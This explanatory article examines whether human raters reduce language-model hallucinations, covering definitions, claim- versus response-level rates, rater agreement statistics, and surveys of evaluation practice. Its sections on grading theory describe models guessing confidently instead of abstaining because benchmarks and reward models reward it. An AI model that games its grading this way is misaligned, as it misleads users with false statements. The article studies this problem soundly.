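# Human Evaluation and LLM Hallucinations: Whether Human Raters Reduce False Statements, and How They Work with Automated Judges

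## What counts as a hallucination, and who judges it

A large language model writes text piece by piece, predicting what is likely to come next. A hallucination is a statement that the model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the source the model had to follow. Organisations that build or buy these models often pay people to read samples of the output and mark hallucinations, and they often say that this lowers the rate of falsehoods. Whether it does depends on how well those people find the errors and how their marks are then used.

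### True and supported are different tests

The definition contains two separate checks, factual accuracy and faithfulness. A statement is factually accurate if it is true of the world, regardless of what is in the prompt or source document. It is faithful if the document or data given to the model supports it. A rater can check faithfulness with the document alone, but checking factual accuracy requires outside evidence, often from a search engine.

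Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, give an example of a summary that is factually correct but unfaithful to its source. A BBC article about asylum quotas mentions "Mr Juncker", and BART, a model that writes summaries, called him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The office and first name are correct, but neither appears in the article. The reverse also happens when a model copies a wrong date from an article, which makes the summary faithful but inaccurate.

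How often an unsupported statement is also false seems to vary widely. The distinction goes back to *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), which split unfaithful passages into intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent something in the source, and extrinsic ones, which add something the source lacks. In the one-sentence news summaries they studied, over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. Cao and colleagues checked 2,838 names, dates and other entities in 800 BART summaries and found a nearly even split among the unsupported ones, with 441 true and 421 not true. The gap may come partly from the units, since one team marked passages and the other marked single entities. It may also come partly from the models, since Maynez and colleagues found that systems pretrained on large bodies of text made more true additions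 than the others.

Some of those 421 entities may not have been false, because the raters labelled an entity non-factual when they found nothing online to prove or disprove it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, also count everything unverifiable as hallucination, but acknowledge that many researchers would not count some of it, such as a model's idea for a research paper. A team that counts unverifiable claims will report a higher hallucination rate than a team that doesn't, on the same text.

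Researchers also disagree about whether falsehood belongs in the definition. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write of "plausible yet incorrect statements", which makes falsehood the defining feature. *HAD* (2025), a paper on hallucination detectors, counts output that is either factually incorrect or unfaithful to its context, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) treats these as two named types. By contrast, *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) follows an argument by Augenstein and colleagues that judging factuality requires an outside authority, whereas judging hallucination requires only the evidence the model was supposed to use. The benchmark paper *HalluLens* (2025) draws the same line, and its new tests for extrinsic hallucination treat the model's training data as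 that evidence. On this view, a model that accurately repeats a myth from its training data has arguably not hallucinated. This distinction is useful for studying why models go wrong, but it doesn't much help the person who receives the myth. The claim that human evaluation reduces falsehoods is made to that person, so the definition has to include falsehood. Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025) found in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* that published evaluations use all of these definitions and some use none.

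### Two rates from the same errors

One summary in the study by Maynez and colleagues mentions "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin" and "the 2016 London mayoral election". The year is correct, though the article did not give it, but no Conservative MP was named Zac Goldwin. A rater who judges the sentence as a whole records one bad summary, while a rater who judges each detail separately records one true addition and one false statement.

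This choice of unit produces two hallucination rates: the claim-level rate, which is the share of claims that are hallucinations, and the response-level rate, which is the share of responses that contain at least one. Suppose a model gives 100 responses of 10 claims each, and 20 of the 1,000 claims are false. The claim-level rate is 2%. If the false claims are all in two responses, the response-level rate is also 2%, but if each is in a different response, it is 20%. If errors were independent, with each claim having a 2% chance of being false, about 18% of responses (1 − 0.98¹⁰) would contain at least one. Neither rate can be calculated from the other without knowing how the errors cluster.

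The difference can reverse a ranking. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company measured errors on prompts typical of ChatGPT use, and the chart OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives both rates for two older models:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
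| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

o3 is very slightly better when measured by claims but worse when measured by responses. One likely reason is that o3 made more claims per response, so each response had more chances to contain an error. Another is that the claim column counts minor errors and the response column leaves them out.

A later case isolates the effect of length better. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the new model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes the gap to the new model making more claims per response. Both figures are fair summaries, but they give very different impressions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the response-level rate, counting any error, along with a check on whether the model repeats the particular mistake a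 user had reported. Both tests use conversations in which users had flagged factual errors, so the absolute error rates are well above those in ordinary use.

A model can lower either rate by abstaining (answering that it does not know). Such an answer contains no false claims but also no useful ones, so a hallucination rate alone does not fully describe a model.

### Raters, judges and reference labels

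A human rater is anyone who labels or scores model outputs, from a crowdworker paid by the item to a physician. The raters in the two summarisation studies were among the more careful. Maynez and colleagues trained theirs in two pilot rounds, then collected three judgements on each of 2,500 article-summary pairs. Cao and colleagues used two of the paper's authors and three graduate students, who looked for each entity in the article and, if the article did not support it, checked sources such as Wikipedia or Google.

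That is slow, so developers increasingly use an automated judge, a language model that labels another model's outputs, with or without web search. For one set of tests on GPT-5, OpenAI had o3 list every relevant factual claim in a response. Other instances of o3 then browsed the web to check the claims in batches of ten, marking each one true, false or unsure. Because o3 was also one of the models tested, it judged some of its own responses.

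Testing a rater or a judge requires a set of right answers, called reference labels. These customarily come from people, and Schmidtová and colleagues describe human evaluation as the field's "gold standard". In one OpenAI test, however, the human labels appeared to be less reliable than the automated ones. People assessed claims that OpenAI's web-connected grader had extracted from ChatGPT responses, and they agreed with the grader on 75%. Staff then reviewed the disagreements by hand and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. OpenAI was checking its own grader and gave no count to support this conclusion, but the result is a reason not to assume that the human label is correct.

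Agreement, the share of items on which two raters (or a rater and a judge) give the same label, has a further problem. It looks impressive whenever errors are rare. Suppose two raters each flag 5% of 1,000 claims as false, and they agree on 94% of the claims. There is only one way to fill in the table:

| | Second rater flags | Second rater passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater flags | 20 | 30 | 50 |
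| First rater passes | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Two raters who flagged 5% of claims at random, without reading them, would both flag a given claim 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05) and both pass it 90.25% of the time (0.95 × 0.95). They would agree on 90.5% of claims by luck. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. It takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most there could have been:

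κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, so 0.37 is rather poor, and the table shows why. With the first rater's labels as the reference, the second rater passed 30 of the 50 false claims. That is a false acceptance rate (the share of wrong outputs marked as correct) of 60%, even though the two raters agreed on 94% of claims overall.

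Kappa also depends on how common errors are. If each rater had flagged half the claims and they had still agreed on 94%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.88. Cao and colleagues report 0.809 on Fleiss's kappa, a statistic similar to Cohen's for more than two raters, on material where about a third of the entities were hallucinations. The same raters might not get the same figure on text with one error in fifty. Neither statistic measures whether the raters are right, because two raters who accept the same plausible falsehood still count as agreeing.

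### Four ways a rating can lower the rate

Human ratings reduce hallucinations only if someone acts on them. Maynez and colleagues found hallucinations in more than 70% of the single-sentence summaries they examined, but their aim was to understand the problem, and they did not change the systems that wrote the summaries. There are four main ways to use ratings to lower the rate.

The best-known method for training a language model on human ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters choose the better of two responses to the same prompt. This is a preference rating, a judgement of overall quality with no separate check of the facts. Engineers then fit a second network, the reward model, to those choices. It usually gives each response a single score r, and fitting adjusts the scores until 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) is as close as possible to the probability that a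 rater prefers response A to response B. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, typically with a penalty for changing too much from the original model. No person reads most of these responses. Factual accuracy affects this training only through the scores, so if raters preferred confident wrong answers to hesitant right ones, training pushes the model towards confident wrong answers.

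Selection is a simpler use of ratings. A team rates samples from several models, or from one model under several prompts, and deploys the best. This doesn't improve any model, but users see fewer errors if the ranking is right. Getting it right can take a lot of data. The shares of o3 and GPT-4o responses with a major error differ by 1.4 percentage points, and with independent samples, the team would need nearly 7,000 responses from each model for a gap that size to be two standard errors from zero. With a hundred ratings per model, it could easily pick the wrong one. The team also has to decide which rate it cares about, since the two rates favour different models here.

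In human review, a person checks an individual output before anyone uses it, and corrects or blocks it if it is wrong. Unlike rating a sample, this can stop an error before it does damage. If a share e of responses contains an error, reviewers check a share c of all responses, and their false acceptance rate is f, then the share of original responses that go out with an error is e × (1 − c × (1 − f)), assuming the reviewers add no mistakes of their own. For example, if 20% of responses contain errors, reviewers check half of all responses, and their false acceptance rate is the 60% from the table above, then 16% of the original responses go out with an error.

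Finally, people can correct an automated judge. They label a sample, compare their labels with the judge's, and rewrite its instructions or retrain it where it makes mistakes. A better judge reduces hallucinations only when it is used to train a model, choose one, or screen its outputs. Cao and colleagues used a judge in training on a small scale, though they built a new one from human labels instead of correcting an existing one. They fitted a simple classifier to a few thousand hand-labelled entities, and it matched the human factuality labels on about 91% of test entities. They then ran it over the summarisation training data and gave the model a negative reward for each entity the classifier labelled non-factual. The resulting summaries were significantly more factual.

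Evidence about one of these routes does not necessarily apply to the others. Experiments that train models on human ratings test the training route directly. Perception experiments, in which people try to tell true statements from false ones, are relevant to both training and review because both depend on a person noticing the error. Studies of agreement between people and automated judges are relevant to correcting a judge and to any selection or screening the judge then does. Field studies of people checking systems in use provide evidence about review but little about training. The theory of grading applies wherever a score determines which answers a model learns to give or which model a team deploys.

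## Theory: how grading affects a model's readiness to guess

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so answering scores higher whenever p is above zero. In OpenAI's post on their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues give the example of a birthday that the model hasn't learned. Guessing "September 10" has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, while leaving the answer blank always earns nothing.

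Kalai and colleagues prove the general case and call the proof trivial. The result matters more if many tests work this way, because developers use test scores to choose training data, methods and finished models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6, and a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, which is probably what "I don't know" would get.

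Kalai and colleagues trace the falsehoods to pretraining rather than to grading. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but nothing about a person predicts their birthday. The paper's theorem implies, roughly, that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a model fresh from pretraining will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to abstain on those questions, but a test that gives no credit for abstaining encourages it to guess.

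### The same questions, with and without guessing

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as the years in which Santa Anna was vice president of Mexico. The post compares two OpenAI models on it:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead of gpt-5-thinking-mini, although o4-mini was wrong almost three times as often. When gpt-5-thinking-mini answered, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini. Deducting even a twentieth of a point per error would reverse the order. Deducting a full point would give o4-mini −51 points per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4, both below the zero that a program would score by always answering "I don't know".

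These are two different models, so guessing may not account for the whole difference. A later experiment avoids this problem by changing the instructions to a single model. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed version of the argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA twice, once with only the questions and once with an added note that errors carried no penalty and it should make its best guess. With the note, abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, while correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8% and wrong ones from 20.8% to 76.7%. If the answers it was already giving stayed the same, only about 9% of the extra answers were right, which suggests the model had been abstaining on questions where its chances were poor.

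This experiment is good evidence that readiness to guess is separate from knowledge. It is weaker evidence that leaderboards make models guess, because it changed a prompt without training a model. OpenAI also released gpt-5-thinking-mini despite its slightly lower accuracy on this test, so accuracy scores evidently don't determine every decision.

### A penalty for wrong answers

The remedy is to make errors cost something. If a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining still scores zero, the average score for answering is p − (1 − p)L. This is above zero when p is greater than L / (1 + L). A test designer who wants answering to pay only above some confidence t therefore sets the penalty at

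L = t / (1 − t)

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold t of 50%, 3 for 75%, and 9 for 90%. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, apparently by mistake, and the 2026 version has 3.) When t is zero, there is no penalty and the grading is ordinary. Giving t points for abstaining has the same effect without a penalty. At a 75% threshold, "I don't know" then earns 0.75, so a guess is worthwhile only if it has a better than 75% chance of earning 1. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses another scale, with 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and zero for abstaining, but the threshold is the same.

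Negative marking is an old idea, used in Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues build on it by proposing that each question state its penalty, which they call an open rubric. They also want this done on the benchmarks developers already compete on, because separate hallucination benchmarks attract little attention. If the penalty is hidden, which model scores best depends on a number only the grader knows. On the SimpleQA figures above, o4-mini wins if the penalty is zero and loses if it is a twentieth of a point.

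They tested the proposal with a simple method of reducing hallucinations: the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. When the questions didn't state the scoring, this cut GPT-5's errors from about 44% to 14% of questions, but also lowered its accuracy from 49% to 42%. A developer who judged the model by accuracy would reject the change. When the questions did state the scoring, the method raised all four models' scores at every penalty. At zero penalty, however, they had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so that result doesn't show that abstaining can raise accuracy, and under ordinary grading it can't.

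Some 2026 evaluations penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues point to the "net score" in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which adds a point for a correct answer and subtracts one for an error, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a benchmark for systems that look up documents before answering, subtracts four points for an error, which puts the threshold at 80%. It doesn't tell the systems about the penalty, because it is meant to measure how they behave as sold. Kalai and colleagues concede that leaving the penalty unstated has some merit, since real users rarely specify a confidence threshold. *I-CALM* (2026) instead states the rewards and penalties in the prompt, without changing the model itself.

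No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use, because a made-up weight limit for a lift does more damage than a made-up expansion of an acronym. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that training with a fixed penalty gives a model one fixed confidence threshold for answering, so a developer for whom errors are more or less harmful generally has to retrain the model or choose another.

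### When the grader makes mistakes

All of this assumes a grader that recognises every wrong answer. Human raters don't, and neither do automated judges. Suppose a rater approves true answers with probability a, false answers with probability f, and abstentions with probability u. Here f is the rater's false acceptance rate. An answer with probability p of being true wins approval with probability pa + (1 − p)f, so guessing pays when

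pa + (1 − p)f > u

If the rater approves true answers more often than false ones, this rearranges to p > (u − f) / (a − f). Ordinary error-free grading is the special case where a is 1 and both f and u are 0, which gives a threshold of zero. Four less perfect raters show how the threshold moves:

| True answers approved (a) | False answers approved (f) | Abstentions approved (u) | Guessing pays when |
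|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | always |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | p is above 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | p is above 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 | p is above 0.5 |

The rater in the top row approves 60% of false answers and 30% of honest "I don't know" answers. A model that maximised this rater's approval would never abstain, even when its answer was certain to be false. If better checking brings f down to 0.1, abstaining becomes the better choice on questions where the model has less than a one-in-four chance of being right. Approving half of all abstentions then raises that threshold to one in two. Abstaining can only be the better choice if the rater approves abstentions more often than falsehoods. A rater can also approve abstentions too often, since if u is higher than a, the model does best by never answering.

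The bottom row suggests that a team could keep the careless rater and compensate by rewarding abstention more. This works in theory, but the threshold is then very sensitive to u. This rater's approval rises only from 60% for an answer that is certainly false to 90% for one that is certainly true, so a change of 0.1 in u moves the threshold by about 0.33. With f at 0.1, the same change moves it by 0.125. The team would have to control quite precisely how its raters treat "I don't know" to make up for their failure to spot errors.

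The same reasoning applies to RLHF. The reward model's average scores for true answers, false answers and abstentions replace a, f and u, and the inequality is otherwise unchanged.

This argument applies to both human and automated graders. A person who approves 60% of falsehoods creates the same incentive to guess as an automated judge that approves 60%. The survey *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that automated judges favour longer responses and often pass fluent falsehoods. But a human rater is an improvement only if that person catches more errors or treats abstentions better. Catching more errors may not be enough if the instructions are bad. Someone who followed WildBench's rubric conscientiously could notice every hallucination in a fair reply and still score it above "I don't know". Later sections examine whether real raters have a low f, using measurements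 of false acceptance after RLHF and of the effect of assertive wording.

### Objections

Real graders care about more than whether an answer is correct. In Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, the academic Wei Xing accepts that confidence thresholds would reduce hallucinations but argues that they would spoil the product, because users want confident answers to any question. He adds that a model needs more computation to assess its own certainty than to guess. These are serious reasons to doubt that companies will adopt the remedy, but they don't contradict the theory. In the terms above, users who dislike "I don't know" have a low u. If human raters share that preference, hiring more of them could increase the incentive to guess, unless they are instructed to grade differently.

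Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that correct, wrong and abstained are not the only possible outcomes. "Sometime in autumn" is a useful answer to a question about a birthday, and asking the user what they meant is often better than guessing or abstaining. Some errors are also much worse than others. A rater can take all this into account in a way that a three-way score can't, but the rater's judgement is then harder to check.

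Models do not exactly follow the score-maximising strategy that the theory describes. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models the penalty for an error and varied it from 0 to 100 points. At 100 points, answering improves the expected score only when confidence is above 99%. The models still answered almost every question, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. On that exam, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence averaged 67% across penalties of 10 points or more, where the threshold for answering is at least 91%. Only about a quarter of its decisions to answer or abstain at these penalties were right given its stated confidence. Automatically applying the threshold to its stated confidence improved its score, scaled by the size of the penalty, from −0.54 to −0.09.

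This finding is in tension with the 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues, in which models did abstain more as the threshold rose. The two studies used different questions, different wording and mostly different models, so it is hard to say which difference matters. Their results may also conflict less than they seem to, because the four models that Kalai and colleagues tested still guessed far too often, scoring below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points. Both studies changed only the prompt. Training a model with the penalty is a stronger intervention, and might work even on a model that ignores a penalty stated in the prompt.

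Even a model that responded perfectly to the penalty would need a good estimate of p, its chance of being right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes that the scoring rule supplies an incentive but doesn't ensure that this estimate is accurate. *CalibraRL* (2026), a paper on training systems that answer from retrieved documents, measured an average gap of about 32 percentage points between a model's confidence and its accuracy, and many of the wrong answers had confidence above 80%. A 3-point penalty would not have stopped those answers, because its threshold is 75%.

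Some errors may not be guesses. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave models descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, followed by one fact that ruled out one of them. Across 2,925 questions, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% depending on the model and its reasoning setting. In many cases the model gave the wrong name even though it correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. They suggest that a familiar association overrides the detail that decides the question. In their example, many models recommend walking to a car wash 50 metres away, presumably because short distances usually go with walking, even though the car has to get there too.

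If the model is confident in such an answer, a penalty for errors won't make it abstain, so a rater who catches the mistake has to supply the correct answer. The experiment doesn't establish how often this happens, because the models had to choose between two names. They might have abstained on some of the questions they got wrong if the test had allowed it.

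## Surveys of practice: how human rating is organised

How many false answers a rater approves depends partly on working conditions, such as the instructions, the time allowed and access to a search engine. Researchers broadly agree on what good conditions are, but published evaluations often omit the details readers need to check for them. Reports from commercial raters suggest that some work under much worse conditions.

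### One claim, from sample to report

Suppose a county council wants to know how often its visitor chatbot makes false statements. The chatbot tells a visitor, "The Harwick Bridge opened in 1931 and was the first in the county to carry trams." In this invented example, the bridge was finished in 1931 but didn't open until March 1932, so the chatbot's date is wrong. The bridge's online encyclopaedia entry gives only "1931".

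The team first draws a random sample of real conversations, because sampling only those that users complained about would overstate the error rate. If about 20% of responses contain an error, 170 responses are enough to estimate the rate to within about 6 percentage points. Comparing two models takes far more. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 20% and 15%, the team needs about 900 responses from each model. With 170 from each, the chance is less than 25%. Statisticians call this calculation a power analysis. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined 284 papers in which people evaluated long-form text, and found a median sample of 170 items and no power analyses.

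Someone then splits each response into claims that a rater can check separately, in this example the ones about the opening date and the trams. Each claim has to make sense on its own, so "it opened in 1931" becomes "the Harwick Bridge opened in 1931".

The guidelines tell raters what counts as a hallucination, which sources to trust, and what to do if they find no evidence. The guidelines need examples because a definition alone leaves many cases unclear. Schmidtová and colleagues quote one evaluation that defined a clean output as "no stuff that is not factual", which wouldn't help a rater decide whether to mark a date that is off by a few months. The council's guidelines classify a wrong date as an error, but they don't explain what "opened" means.

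Raters also need training. Mei and colleagues had to train three contributors to check papers against a list of 37 questions. Over three weeks, the contributors attended an introductory meeting, coded ten papers independently, discussed their mistakes one to one with the lead authors, and coded five more. In the last round they gave the same answer as the lead authors on only 81% of the yes-or-no questions, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.51, even though most of these questions were about whether a paper mentioned something. (A passage that the paper offers as a model of good reporting gives 73% and 0.54, apparently for the same exercise.)

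A rater who looks up the bridge online quickly finds the encyclopaedia entry, which seems to confirm 1931. To discover the mistake, the rater needs a second source, such as a newspaper report of the opening ceremony. A rater with two minutes for the task will probably accept the claim.

At least two people should label each claim, without seeing each other's labels or an automated judge's. In an opinion piece for the Hindustan Times, the software engineer Spurthi Tallam describes a controlled study in which crowdworkers did subjective labelling tasks with and without a model's suggestions. The suggestions made them more confident and shifted their labels towards the model's, but didn't make them faster. The effect may be smaller for dates, which are less subjective, although a rater short of time has an obvious reason to accept a suggested answer.

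Suppose three raters label the bridge claim. Two check only the encyclopaedia and mark it true, while the third finds the newspaper report and marks it false. The team measures agreement before anyone discusses the claim, because discussion would hide the disagreement. If it then settled the dispute by majority vote, it would record the claim as true. An adjudicator who reads the evidence would mark it false, add a rule that "opened" means open to the public, and recheck any earlier labels that the rule affects.

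Around 30% of the papers that Mei and colleagues examined described how they resolved disagreements. Majority voting was the most common method, at 38%, followed by averaging at 24% and a consensus process at 17%. Voting works well against occasional slips, since two raters seldom make the same slip on the same claim, but it works poorly when most raters rely on the same inadequate source.

Finally, the team reports the rate, its unit and its margin of error, along with the guidelines, the raters' backgrounds, how much they agreed and how disagreements were settled. Readers can then see, for example, that the council counts a date that is off by a few months as an error, and give the rate less weight if they think that is too strict.

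### Binary labels, severity scales, spans and comparisons

Raters can record the bridge error in several ways:

| Format | What the rater records | What the team can calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Binary label | "False" | The share of claims or responses with an error |
| Severity scale | "2 out of 5, minor error" | How many errors there are at each level |
| Marked span | "1931", highlighted in the answer | Where errors occur and how many there are |
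| Pairwise comparison | "The other answer is better" | How often one model's answers beat another's |

Binary labels are the most direct way to calculate a hallucination rate, and they make it easy to compare raters. But with binary labels, a wrong date for a bridge counts the same as a wrong drug dose.

A severity scale separates those two errors, but raters may set the boundaries between levels differently, and averaging the scores can hide serious errors. Suppose 1 means no error and 5 means a dangerous one. A model with nine answers scored 1 and one scored 5 averages 1.4, and so does a model with six answers scored 1 and four scored 2, although the first made a dangerous error and the second made only minor ones. A team that uses a severity scale should therefore report how many answers received each score.

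Marked spans are more useful for correcting the answer or building an automated detector because they identify the words at fault. However, agreement between raters is harder to measure. If one rater highlights "1931" and another highlights "opened in 1931", they have found the same error but share only one of the three highlighted words. Raters also can't use a span to mark something the answer should have included.

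Pairwise comparison spares raters from applying an absolute standard, but it can't produce a hallucination rate. A rater may reasonably prefer an answer that dates the bridge to 1931 over one that dates it to 1911, even though both are wrong. The answer with the worse date may even win on style. Schmidtová and colleagues mention an earlier survey that recommended best-worst scaling, in which raters pick the best and worst of several outputs. This gets more information from each judgement but still produces only a ranking.

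Of the 64 hallucination evaluations that Schmidtová and colleagues reviewed, 28 used categories, such as hallucinated or not, 14 used a rating scale with a few fixed points, 12 used spans and only five used pairwise comparison. Pairwise comparison was more common in the broader set of papers that Mei and colleagues examined, where 22% used it and 26% used binary labels. Many of those papers evaluated qualities such as coherence, for which an acceptable absolute level is hard to define. A binary label for each claim, with a severity score for the false ones, is probably the best default for measuring a hallucination rate.

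### What published evaluations report

Schmidtová and colleagues found their 64 evaluations by searching 12,418 papers published between 2019 and 2024 at nine computational linguistics conferences and journals. Of these, 731 mentioned both hallucination (or confabulation) and human evaluation. They ranked the 731 by how often the terms appeared and checked the top 150 by hand, keeping papers in which people had evaluated hallucination specifically. After they removed six that reused existing labels, 61 papers remained, three of which contained two evaluations. The ranking favours papers that discuss hallucination at length, so the selected papers may describe their evaluations more fully than most.

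Twenty-seven of the evaluations gave no agreement figure. (A chart in the same paper shows only 20 without an agreement metric, which may mean that seven named a statistic but not its value.) Of the 37 that gave one, Schmidtová and colleagues classed agreement as high in 20, medium in 15 and low in only two. They suspect that some teams with poor agreement chose not to report it. If so, the published figures make raters look more consistent than they are.

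Twenty-two evaluations reported quality assurance, most often a pilot study. Forty-six included guidelines, but only six gave raters examples. Eight reported all ten attributes that Schmidtová and colleagues considered essential: the definition of hallucination, the type of annotation, the guidelines, the interface, the agreement statistic, quality assurance, and the raters' number, identity, skills and pay.

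Mei and colleagues found even less detail in their broader sample. They used language models to search 9,172 papers from 2023 to 2025 for those that studied long-form text and included human evaluation. They then read a sample of 356 of the selected papers from 2024 and 2025 by hand, and 284 qualified. They checked each of these for 20 details and expected most studies to report 15 or 16. The median was seven, although they counted even a brief mention of a detail.

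The two surveys overlap on several points:

| Reported in the paper | Schmidtová and colleagues, 64 evaluations of hallucination | Mei and colleagues, 284 papers on long-form text |
|---|---|---|
| Number of raters | 83% | 77% |
| Guidelines | 72% | about 50% |
| Agreement figure | 58% | 46% |
| Raters' pay | 42% | 29% |
| Quality assurance | 34% | 22% |

An earlier survey, *LongEval* (2023), had similar results. Of the 44 papers it covers in which people evaluated summaries of long documents, only 12 reported agreement between raters and nine provided the interface or instructions. The three samples are too different to show whether practice is getting better or worse.

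Researchers may well have trained their raters and then cut the description to save space, so a missing detail doesn't prove that they skipped the step. But many of these conferences use a checklist that asks authors for the full instructions they gave participants, and 14 of the 47 papers in the Schmidtová survey that should have followed it still didn't provide their guidelines. The survey team assigned each paper to one author and didn't measure agreement among its readers, though two authors later rechecked every entry.

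Only seven of the 64 evaluations checked outputs against outside knowledge, and for another 11 it was unclear what the raters checked against. This is not a fault in itself, since nearly half the evaluations were of summaries, which raters usually check for faithfulness to the source text. But it means most of this research provides little evidence on how well people check factual accuracy.

Poor documentation also affects automated judges. At EMNLP, one of the field's main conferences, the share of papers that used both human raters and an automated judge to assess the same qualities rose from 4% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, then fell to 12% in 2025. Mei and colleagues found no obvious improvement in reporting when papers used human labels to test a judge. If two raters had voted to accept the 1931 date, a judge that correctly rejected it would be marked wrong, and a reader who didn't know how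 the team settled disagreements couldn't tell why.

### Commercial raters

Both surveys cover academic work, and companies usually publish less about their raters. The evidence on commercial practice comes mainly from leaked documents and workers' accounts, which show what happens to some raters but reveal little about how common it is.

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes the guides that OpenAI's contractors follow when they rate ChatGPT's replies to real users. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user wants, then rates and critiques a set of replies. The set contains four replies, each scored from 1 to 7, according to *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete*, Punto Informatico's Italian summary of this reporting. Raters pay extra attention to medical, legal or financial answers that lack sources. One guide describes an excellent response as one that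 understands the user's intent, gives helpful and accurate assistance, and has a clear, natural and "appropriately warm" style.

Accuracy is therefore only one part of the score. The bridge answer could get a 6 for being clear and friendly, and someone who saw only the score wouldn't know about the date. The guides show that one large human rating project produces something closer to preference ratings than to a count of false claims. They don't show that OpenAI neglects facts, since it also measures factual errors separately with its web-connected grader.

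Some raters have had to judge subjects they don't know. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relays a December 2024 TechCrunch report that Google changed its instructions for raters at the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic. Raters could previously skip prompts that required expertise they lacked, for example in coding or maths. Under the new instructions, they had to rate the parts they understood and add a note about their lack of expertise instead of skipping the prompt. One contractor asked whether skipping wasn't meant to give the task to someone better.

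Google replied that raters also give feedback on style and format, which doesn't always require expertise. It added that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, in aggregate, help it measure how well its systems work. This is a reasonable defence if Google separates the notes from the ratings and sends the unchecked facts to someone qualified. Otherwise, an answer with good formatting and a wrong dose could count as good. Google's reply also implies that these ratings lower the rate of falsehoods only if staff act on the totals.

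The most systematic evidence on time and training comes from campaigners. For its report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Communications Workers of America union worked with the advocacy group TechEquity to survey 160 data workers in the United States. More than half of those who worked to an estimated time per task felt it was often too short for accurate work, and 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks they lacked adequate training for. The union wants to organise these workers, and people with complaints may have been more likely to respond. Data work also includes jobs other than rating chatbots. The figures are therefore better evidence that the problem exists than of its exact size.

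Individual accounts are similar. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a contractor who goes by the name Victoria says that an AI lab sharply cut the time for each task and that she received no pay for tasks that ran over. She adds that team leaders rarely answered questions when the guidelines changed. In SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool*, a writer who had done similar work for several firms also found the time too short for a thorough result. Conditions vary, though. A rater on the platform Outlier told Nieman Lab that she mostly works in 30-minute blocks and checks answers on literature, maths and health, including whether an explanation of Hamlet's soliloquy fits current thinking.

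These accounts describe a bad incentive, though none of them measures how many errors the raters missed. A rater on Victoria's terms might lose the payment for a task by looking for a second source on the Harwick Bridge, but would be paid on time if they accepted the encyclopaedia's date.

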